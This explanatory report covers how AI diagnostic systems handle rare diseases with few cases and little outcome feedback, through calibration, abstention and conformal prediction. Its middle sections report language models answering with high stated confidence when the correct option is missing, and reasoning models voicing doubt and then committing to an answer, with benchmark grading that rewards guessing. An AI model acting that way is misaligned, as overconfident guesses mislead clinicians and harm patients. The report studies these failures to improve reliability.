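# AI decisions with few examples and little outcome feedback: calibration, abstention and deferral

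## What few cases and few known outcomes can show

An AI system that diagnoses, forecasts or classifies usually gives its answer with a confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. People act on both. A doctor may start treatment at 95% and order another test at 60%, so a wrong number can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Developers check the numbers against the outcomes of earlier cases. This works well for spam filters and next-day rain forecasts, where there are millions of cases and the outcomes are soon known. It works badly in the *data-poor tail*, the part of a domain where cases are so rare that few or no labelled examples exist. It also works badly where there is little *outcome feedback*, meaning that people seldom learn whether a decision was right, and rare diseases have both problems.

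A hospital's diagnostic system may have to assess someone who could be the thirteenth confirmed patient worldwide with a disease. Having so few known patients is ordinary for a rare disease. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,728 diseases in Orphanet, the European reference database for rare diseases. For 79% of them, the database has no measured prevalence, only a count of patients or families in published reports, and 2,610 of the diseases have 99,795 reported patients in total, an average of about 38 each. *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of patient records for testing diagnostic software, with an average of 14 patients per disease. Yet hospitals regularly see patients with rare diseases. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare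 diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 3.5–5.9% of people have one, although 84.5% of the diseases analysed affect fewer than one person in a million.

### Three shortages

The most familiar shortage is of training examples, which developers have ways to ease. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RaDaR, a model trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic cases written by other language models. The synthetic cases seem to have helped with the rarest diseases.

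Invented patients are much less useful for checking. If RaDaR diagnoses them correctly, that shows it agrees with the models that generated them, which may share its mistakes. The developers therefore held back real cases for their main test, up to three for each of 3,727 diseases. RaDaR listed the right disease among its top five in 70% of cases when the record held decisive evidence, and in 43% when it held only early signs. Those averages are fairly precise because they come from thousands of patients, but the accuracy for any one disease is based on three patients at most. Checks on everyday hospital notes are smaller still. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, 2026) had 145 patients for all rare diseases together after four medical annotators had confirmed the diagnoses.

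The twelve confirmed patients are only those whose disease someone managed to identify. In routine practice, according to the review *From Single Cells to Diagnosis*, genome sequencing finds a diagnosis in only 20–25% of patients with a suspected rare disease; *One-Sided Matching Portal (OSMP)* reports a higher figure, about 40% of tested families. For everyone else, nobody can check whether the system's answer was right. The problem is milder for common illnesses, but emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* reported that they often heard nothing more about a diagnosis unless the patient came back. Sometimes the decision itself determines which outcomes are recorded, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

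A system diagnosing the thirteenth patient has five options. It can name one disease, give a set of possible diagnoses, or request more information, such as a gene test, before answering. It can also defer, which means passing the case to a named specialist or another system that then decides, or it can give no answer. Which option is sensible depends on how far people can trust the system's confidence.

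### What a stated probability means

The usual standard for confidence is *calibration*, agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a medical illustration: among all patients to whom a well-calibrated system assigns a 70% probability of a disease, about 70% have it. In symbols, if X is the description of a patient, f(X) the stated probability, and Y equals 1 when the disease is present and 0 when it is absent, then calibration requires

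E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

Calibration is a property of groups of patients, and a weak one by itself. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease, a system that assigns every patient a risk of 1 in 10,000 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the patient who has it.

To check or repair calibration, developers need a *calibration set* of labelled cases that they keep out of training and use to set a threshold or test the model's confidence. In medicine such sets are often small because, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out, labelled data is scarce and a large set may be out of reach. If there are only twelve patients, each one placed in the calibration set leaves one fewer to train on. Developers can train on eleven patients, test on the twelfth and repeat until they have tested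 on each patient once, but this tests twelve slightly different models, none of them quite the one that goes into use.

A good result in one population may also not hold in another. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the population a system was built on and the one it is used on. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on patient records from four hospitals, and its accuracy ranged from 48% at a women's and children's hospital in Singapore to 84% at a hospital in Xi'an. They interpret the results as a sign of robustness because RaDaR beat the other open models at every site. That is fair as a comparison between models, but a doctor at the Singapore hospital who relied on the Xi'an figure would have greatly overestimated RaDaR's accuracy.

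Even a correct probability doesn't show why the system is uncertain. Suppose it puts the chance of the rare disease at 50%. Two diseases may look identical at this stage, with half of such patients turning out to have each. This uncertainty comes from noise (researchers call it *aleatoric*), and a thousand more patients with the same kind of record would not change the figure. Or the system may have seen almost nothing like this patient, so that 50% is little more than a default. This uncertainty comes from ignorance (*epistemic*), and more examples could move the figure a long way in either direction. To reduce the first kind, the hospital needs a new kind of measurement, such as a gene test that separates the two diseases. For the second, it may be enough to find a specialist who has seen some of the twelve.

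### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the system is right about all twelve known patients, none of whom it saw in training. How bad could it still be? If it errs on a share p of such patients, independently from one to the next, its chance of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)^n. A high error rate makes a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

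(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For twelve patients this gives 22%. A system that misses more than one patient in five could have produced the perfect record.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation is called the "rule of three".

| Cases, all correct | Highest error rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
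|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 38 | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| 145 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of cases to plan for, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases if the system makes no errors and 473 if it makes one. The 2,610 diseases that Orphanet documents by case counts have an average of 38 known patients each. A developer who tested a system on all 38 patients and found no errors still could not rule out an error rate of 7%. Most rare diseases therefore have too few cases to demonstrate a 1% error rate, however good the system is.

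Medical researchers have long faced this problem in small early trials, where they watch a few patients for side effects and often see none. Carter and Woolson (2004) derived the bound for such trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. In one of their examples, the cancer drug cisplatin can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate to rule out. Carter and Woolson warn against treating zero events in a few patients as proof of safety.

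The bound is an upper limit, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can overstate how often those side effects occur. A system that answers correctly for all twelve of twelve patients may be excellent, but twelve patients are too few to show it.

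The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the twelve patients are independent draws from the same population as the thirteenth (some methods need only a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability). Case reports often describe siblings, and journals tend to publish the clear cases. If the twelve patients come from four families and relatives look much alike, the evidence is closer to four cases than to twelve, and the ceiling for four is 53%.

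### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

All of this concerns patients who have the disease. Far more patients do not have it, and errors in their cases are of a different kind.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of those who have the disease) and 99% specificity (it clears 99% of those who do not). Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. So of the 10,098 people flagged, only 99 have the disease, or about one in a hundred. For the disease with twelve known patients, if those twelve were the only ones, testing all 8.2 billion people alive with an equally accurate test would raise about 82 million false alarms.

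The first alarm raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A second alarm from a test of the same quality raises them to nearly even, provided that the two tests' errors are independent. This is a simple argument for gathering more information before answering.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, so a developer's figure can be much higher than a clinic's. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening model that estimates from a patient's first visit to the doctor whether they have any rare disease. The model reached a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.5%, and 81.8% of its alarms were correct. But rare diseases made up about a quarter of the cases in the dataset, and the developers intend the model for every first visit in primary care. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated that 3.5–5.9%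 of the whole population has a rare disease. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 30–43% of alarms correct. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people who see a doctor are more often ill than the general population. Even so, neither the 82% nor a confidence score calibrated to the original mix of patients would hold in primary care.

### Why calibration is hard to measure on a few cases

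With twelve patients, even a crude calibration check has little power to catch such problems. A system whose stated confidence is 70% should get eight or nine of the twelve right, but a system that is right only half the time will get eight or more right in 19% of such tests.

When cases are few, chance can also inflate the standard measure, *expected calibration error*. Developers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin, they compare the average stated probability with the share of cases that came true, and they then average the gaps across bins. If a bin holds only one patient, to whom the system gave a probability of 70%, the share that came true is either 0% or 100%, so the gap is either 70 or 30 points, even if 70% was exactly right. Because the measure counts every gap as positive, this noise does not cancel when developers average over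 bins.

Chatterjee and Barber work out the size of the effect for a perfectly calibrated model whose stated probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal bins and n cases, the expected value of the squared version of the measure is

K/(6n) × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

A faultless model has a true calibration error of zero. But for ten bins and twelve patients, the formula gives 0.10. The square root of that is 0.32, so the model's probabilities appear to be typically off by 32 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the figure drops to 4 points.

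Two hundred cases are also too few to measure calibration reliably. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and the customary 15 bins, and the standard measure of calibration error was systematically too high. They found that this bias is worst when calibration is perfect. It can lead developers to choose the wrong method for correcting a model's confidence. When they compared three correction methods on ten image models, selecting by the standard measure gave the right method for three models, while selecting by a less biased measure of their own gave it for seven.

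Besides being biased, calibration estimates from few cases vary by chance. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets from 771 test sentences and measured one language model's calibration error on each. The results varied five times as much with 50 sentences as with 500, partly because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. Allowing for the overlap leaves a factor of about three, which is what theory predicts for ten times the data. In a practical example from *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the smallest training run left 14 items for adjusting the model's confidence. Measured calibration error was 9.6% with a tenth of the training data and 4.1% with a fifth, but similar differences also appeared between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

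Better measures reduce the bias, but their estimates still scatter. Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that sorts cases by stated probability and multiplies the errors of neighbouring cases, so that the noise averages out to zero for a calibrated model. Their guaranteed margin of error, which needs no assumptions about the model, is ±0.88 for twelve cases at 95% confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

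### Where feedback does not arrive

Much of the work on AI *alignment*, which means getting a system to behave as its designers and users intend, relies on people marking what the system did wrong and training it again. Feedback of this kind also seems to help people match their confidence to their accuracy. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports an experiment in which 125 Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. After each one, one group learned whether their diagnosis was right, another also learned why, and a third got no feedback. On ten further X-rays, the match between confidence and correctness (an R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.12, 0.19 and 0.05 respectively. All three are low, and the experiment does not show whether the interns became better at judging their own certainty or only better at reading X-rays.

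For the disease with twelve patients there is no such series of X-rays. If the system is overconfident about that disease, its errors will mostly go unnoticed, and there will be nothing to retrain it on. Overall accuracy won't reveal the problem either, because if a disease makes up one case in 10,000, getting every one of those cases wrong lowers accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Rare cases with little data are therefore an alignment problem as well as a statistical one, since developers can't rely on feedback to correct the system. How it handles the thirteenth patient depends on the examples its developers chose, the starting assumptions they gave it about rare conditions, and the confidence level below which they made it stop and hand the case over. Unless they made special provision for rare diseases, the system will judge its confidence about that patient the way it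 learned to with common ones.

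## Where a model's confidence comes from and why it fails on rare cases

Developers can get a confidence estimate for an AI system's answer by reading the probabilities the model computes, asking the model how sure it is, repeating the question to see whether the answers agree, or measuring how closely the new case resembles the training data. Each signal can be useful on common cases, but each is less reliable on rare ones, for a different reason.

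### Class probabilities

A classifier takes in a patient's record and computes a score for each disease on its list. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score for disease i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three diseases become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts the scores so that the correct diagnosis gets a high probability on average across the training cases.

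The probabilities of the diseases on the list always add up to 100%, so if a patient's disease isn't on it, the whole 100% goes to diseases the patient doesn't have. A disease with twelve known patients may be on the list, but twelve cases among a million barely affect the average that training optimises.

The formula also doesn't lower the confidence for an unusual patient. Suppose a simple model scores each of two diseases by multiplying each laboratory value by a weight and adding up the results. For one patient the two scores differ by 2, which gives the more likely disease a probability of 88%. For a patient whose values are all twice as extreme, the difference is 4 and the probability rises to 98%, even if no patient in the training data had such values.

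Language models use the same formula to choose their next word, so developers can read off the probability of, say, option B in a multiple-choice question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text, but less well after the reinforcement learning that followed.

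### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. The model generates that number as it does any other text, so it will match the model's accuracy only if training tied such numbers to outcomes. For a rare disease, very few outcomes are available for that training.

Good calibration on ordinary questions does little to prevent overconfidence on unusual ones. In one test in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-5 answered 82% of medical questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 81%, very close to its accuracy. The researchers also removed the right answer from the options, so that the model should have *abstained*, or declined to answer. GPT-5 abstained on only 19% of these questions, and its average confidence was still 69%. The older GPT-4o abstained on 38%, with an average confidence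 of 86%. A model that has never learned about a patient's disease is in a similar position, because the right answer is not among those it would consider.

A newer model has the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 legal questions by choosing the court ruling that fitted a passage. When none of the options was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those wrong choices. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models. Discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong choices, so the model's stated confidence was somewhat informative. But the researchers point out that finding such a threshold requires labelled data, which rare cases lack.

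### Agreement among answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can ask it ten times and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. With free text they first have to decide which answers count as the same. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

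H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they scatter.

Suppose four of ten answers are "Fabry disease", three "Anderson–Fabry disease", two "alpha-galactosidase A deficiency" and one "multiple sclerosis". If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.28, and the model seems very unsure. But the first three are names for the same inherited disease. If answers are grouped by meaning, the split is nine to one and the entropy is 0.33.

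Both measures show how much a model's answers vary, which is a different matter from whether they are right. A model that has learned almost nothing about Fabry disease may answer "multiple sclerosis" ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero. (Unanimous wrong answers also matter for choosing a threshold for answering, a subject for the section on selective prediction.)

Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, compared several of these signals on published case reports from seven diagnostic classes. They measured each signal's AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is chance). The AUROC was 76% for class probabilities and 58% for agreement among repeated answers. Agreement may have scored lower partly because they ran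 the models with little randomness, which makes repeated answers similar whether or not they are right.

The paper's own method reached 92%. For each candidate diagnosis, a language model writes descriptions of invented patients, and the diagnosis whose descriptions most resemble the real case gets the highest probability. This works only if the model can accurately describe patients with the disease, which is doubtful for a disease that barely appears in its training data.

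Answers vary more between different models than when one model is asked repeatedly. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of language models to diagnose rare-disease patients from the information available at a first visit. Together, the models proposed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per patient. A system trained to combine their answers put the right disease first in 65.5% of cases, against 57.1% for GPT-5 alone. It was right in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the models got wrong. Disagreement between models is therefore informative, but developers need many cases with known diagnoses to learn how to weigh it. Models trained on similar texts may also all miss the same disease.

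### Detectors of unfamiliar cases

A neural network represents an image or a note internally as a list of numbers. A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far that list is from those of the training cases and flags the case if the distance exceeds a threshold, regardless of the model's answer. Developers can build one without examples of the rare disease, which makes this approach attractive for rare cases.

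TRUECAM, a framework for distinguishing two subtypes of lung cancer on tissue slides, includes such a detector. An ordinary two-subtype classifier assigns every slide to one of the two, even if the slide shows some other cancer. TRUECAM constrains its network to keep clearly different slides apart in its internal representation, and adds a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The framework also discards ambiguous parts of the slide and uses conformal prediction, which the next section covers.

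In *AI-based anomaly detection for clinical-grade histopathological diagnostics*, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on common findings in stomach and colon biopsies and had it flag whatever looked different. In their collection, the ten most common findings accounted for about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases, including many cancers, made up the remaining 10%. The chance that the model scored a biopsy with an uncommon disease as more unusual than one with a common finding (the AUROC) was 95% for the stomach and 91% for the colon.

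Pooling all the rare diseases in this way greatly reduces the share of alarms that are false. Among 1,000 such biopsies, about 100 would show something uncommon. Suppose a detector caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the other 900, which is 135. Then 40% of its alarms would be correct. For the single disease affecting one person in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms were correct, even with a far more accurate test. But a flag doesn't show which disease is present, so a pathologist still has to work out what the biopsy shows.

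A good average also doesn't prove that the detector catches any particular disease. Dippel and colleagues used 5,423 cases in all. If a tenth of them were spread evenly over 56 diseases, each disease would have about ten cases. A detector that correctly flagged all ten could still miss a quarter of patients with that disease.

Detectors also respond to unusual appearance, which only partly overlaps with rarity. A detector would miss a rare disease whose early signs are tiredness and joint pain, because those signs are familiar, but it may flag a common disease on a badly stained slide.

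### Why language models guess

A model with a usable measure of its own uncertainty could reply "I don't know" when its uncertainty is high. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training discourages this. Their argument covers both pretraining and the tests that developers use afterwards.

The pretraining part concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The share of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see new ones soon. So about 20% of birthday statements in new text would be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A model that imitates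 such text will make statements about these people at roughly the same rate, and a guessed date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues prove this by way of an easier task. Imagine a list that is half true statements and half random false ones, and use the model to sort them by treating every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as true. They show that the model's rate of generating falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. For birthdays that never appeared in training, it can't sort them better than chance. With at least 99% probability, this leads to

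error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small.

A well-calibrated model must make errors. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, the calibrated probability for each date is 1/365. That probability is correct, and the error arises when the model outputs a date anyway. It could output "I don't know" instead, but then its output would no longer match the training text, where people who mention a birthday usually know it.

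The correction terms make the bound on the error rate lower than s, the share of facts seen once. If s is 20%, the bound is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. With 10,000 examples it falls below zero, so it sets no useful minimum. The bound describes an average over a large body of facts, so it can't give an error rate for one disease with twelve patients.

Facts about diseases are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has learned how kidneys fail can infer much about a rare kidney disease, although the name of the gene responsible is closer to an arbitrary fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, assumes that every statement missing from the training data is about equally likely to be true. That assumption fails in medicine, where existing knowledge makes some diagnoses far more plausible than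 others. The argument is therefore best read as explaining why models make things up about rarely mentioned facts, without establishing how large the effect is in medicine.

A finished product could still avoid such errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could look up answers in a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could also teach a model to abstain during the further training that follows pretraining.

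The argument about tests explains why this often fails. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess every time. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way.

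They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and guessing at 10% becomes a very bad bet. The rule rewards good judgement only in models that have some idea of p, so it can't supply the missing knowledge about a rare disease.

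### What happens when the answer is missing

If rewards for correct answers encourage guessing, training that relies heavily on such rewards should make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found this for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The researchers made some mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information needed to solve them.

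One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer, so part of the problem is how models act on uncertainty they have already expressed.

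Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, so size did not help either. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient information, the models almost never abstained. Telling the models when to abstain improved results, which suggests that some of the failure comes from their default behavior.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and also traced poor abstention to reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Training that rewarded efficient reasoning made them better at abstaining, so the problem seems to come from what developers reward rather than from reasoning itself.

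A model can also ask for more information before deciding, as doctors do. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, at which point it became enough. A senior colleague settled disagreements. The researchers gave the notes to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

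When the models saw whole notes and were explicitly allowed to abstain, most still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Gemma-3-27B did so for over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. In another test, the models saw the notes one section at a time and were not told to ask questions. When the first section was insufficient, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. Diagnoses that came too early were less accurate.

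Only about 94 of the notes (9%) were insufficient, so a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too small to change the conclusion. Safe-Psych also left out rare cases, because unusual details could have identified patients. This is a more serious limit for this report, since the results show how models handle incomplete notes about mostly familiar disorders.

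The widely reported study *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) measured something else, though it seems to show an even larger failure. It tested 21 models on 29 standardised patient cases, from the first list of possible diagnoses to treatment. With all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. On the early list of possible diagnoses, the models often failed more than 80% of the time.

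That 80% comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which required a model to include every correct option and exclude every incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 17% of cases. The differences between stages were much smaller when measured by the share correct. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored only 5 points lower on possible diagnoses than on choosing tests.

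Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early. Their results fit this explanation, but a model that listed too many diagnoses would also have failed. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in normal use. The study gives good reason not to rely on a model's first list, but it doesn't show whether the models' confidence was too high.

### Training a model to recognise missing evidence

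Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained four open language models to give a diagnosis and say whether the evidence for it was sufficient. They used hospital notes that met the official criteria for a diagnosis and hid some of the evidence in half of them. They call the resulting models ConfiDx.

Before training, the best of the four models recognised only 6% of the incomplete notes about the twelve diseases in the training data. After training, the four models recognised 59–66% of them. The average was 47% on six other diseases, which the researchers had set aside because there were few notes on them. The models had learned something general about missing evidence, but they still missed it in more than half of the incomplete notes on unfamiliar diseases.

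With a tenth of the training notes, the share recognised was only 15%. When the researchers repeated roughly the same number of notes until the training set was back to full size, the share rose to 53%. So a model may not need a wide variety of examples to learn the skill, though a tenth of this training set was still about 1,700 notes.

Hiding evidence is a convenient way to create incomplete notes, but it makes the task more orderly than real practice. The researchers knew which criterion each note no longer met, and they excluded diseases without clear criteria. Doctors may not yet have agreed on criteria for a disease with twelve known patients, in which case nobody could say with authority which evidence was missing.

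### Accurate systems with unknown confidence

Systems built for rare diseases have become quite accurate. DeepRare, described in *Nature* in February 2026, combines a language model with search and specialised medical tools. It ranked the right disease first for 105 of 163 patients (64.4%), while physicians did so for 89 (54.6%). However, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang et al., 2025) cautions that DeepRare depends on someone first extracting the patient's symptoms accurately.

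A doctor can't tell from DeepRare's 64.4% accuracy how far to trust an individual answer. If DeepRare gave every diagnosis a confidence of 95%, its accuracy would be the same, but it would be overconfident by about 31 percentage points.

An average can also hide large differences in accuracy between types of disease. Yang and colleagues' RareSeek-R1, a language model for rare diseases, named the right disease first for 68.4% of patients in their main test. Its accuracy was above 80% for rare tumours but only 28.6% for rare immune diseases.

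## Conformal prediction with a small calibration set

A model's confidence is unreliable on rare cases, so developers can compare it with real outcomes and correct for the errors. *Conformal prediction* does this by turning the model's scores into a set of answers that includes the correct answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary system might answer "B", perhaps with a probability of 75%, while a conformal system might answer "B or D" at a confidence level of 95%. The doctor can then order a test to distinguish B from D.

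The share of cases in which the set contains the true answer is its *coverage*. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the 1990s. Its guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, and for any number of calibration cases. That makes the method look ideal for rare cases, but the guarantee is much less useful with few calibration cases than it sounds.

### The algorithm

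The most widely used version is *split* conformal prediction, which goes back to 2002. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on some of the labelled cases and keep the other n as the calibration set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the case x badly. For a classifier, a simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration case, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
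4. Choose a, the share of cases in which the set may miss the truth. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
5. For a new case, include every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has ten calibration patients, and the model gave their true diseases probabilities of 92%, 88%, 81%, 77%, 70%, 64%, 55%, 41%, 30% and 12%. For 90% coverage, k is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10. The threshold is therefore the worst of the ten scores, and the set includes every disease with a probability of at least 12%. If a new patient's probabilities for four diseases are 55%, 25%, 14% and 6%, the set contains the first three. For 80% coverage, k is 9, the minimum probability rises to 30%, and only the first disease remains. For 95% coverage, k is 11, but there are only ten scores.

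Any of the confidence signals from the previous section can serve as the score. If the answer is a number, such as the height of a storm surge, developers can use the distance between forecast and outcome, and the set becomes an interval around the forecast. A bad score makes the sets larger but does not lower their coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that even if the scores are random noise, the sets will contain enough randomly selected answers to reach the chosen coverage rate.

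Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that scores that rank the possible answers by their true probability give the smallest sets on average. One minus the model's probability is therefore a very good score when the model's probabilities are right, which is doubtful for rare diseases. This score also tends to cover easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. A common alternative adds up the probabilities of all diseases that the model ranks at or above the answer, so the third disease in the example would score 55% + 25% + 14% = 94%.

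### Why the average coverage is right

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ as exchangeable if (Z₁, …, Zₘ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) for every reordering σ.

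Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though the draws are not independent. But if two of the calibration patients are siblings and the new patient comes from another family, the cases are not exchangeable, because swapping the new patient with one of the siblings would leave only one sibling in the calibration set. The cases are also not exchangeable if the hospital changed its laboratory tests between the calibration cases and the new one.

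If the cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the developers fixed the model before looking at any of them. Line up the n calibration scores with the score of the new patient's true disease. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The set contains the true disease exactly when that place is k or lower, so the average coverage is

k/(n + 1),

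which is at least 1 − a because k was rounded up, and less than 1 − a + 1/(n + 1). For the hospital with ten calibration patients it is 10/11, or 91%. Ties can only raise the coverage. They are common when the score comes from a language model's stated confidence, since models tend to give round numbers.

The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new patient's score is ranked with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration scores, taking the ninth as the threshold because nine is 90% of ten would give an average coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

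### How few cases are too few

A finite threshold exists only if k is no larger than n, so n must be at least 1/a − 1. That is 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity and the set contains every possible answer, so it always includes the correct one but gives the doctor no information.

No method can avoid this minimum without assuming more about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues show that any method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction. To see why the minimum holds, suppose a method has eight calibration cases and, for some group of nine patients, leaves one patient's true disease out of its prediction set when the other eight are used for calibration. If the nine arrive in random order, that patient is the one being predicted one time in nine, so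 the method misses the truth at least 11% of the time, which is too often for 90% coverage. To guarantee 90% coverage for every group, the method must always include every possible disease.

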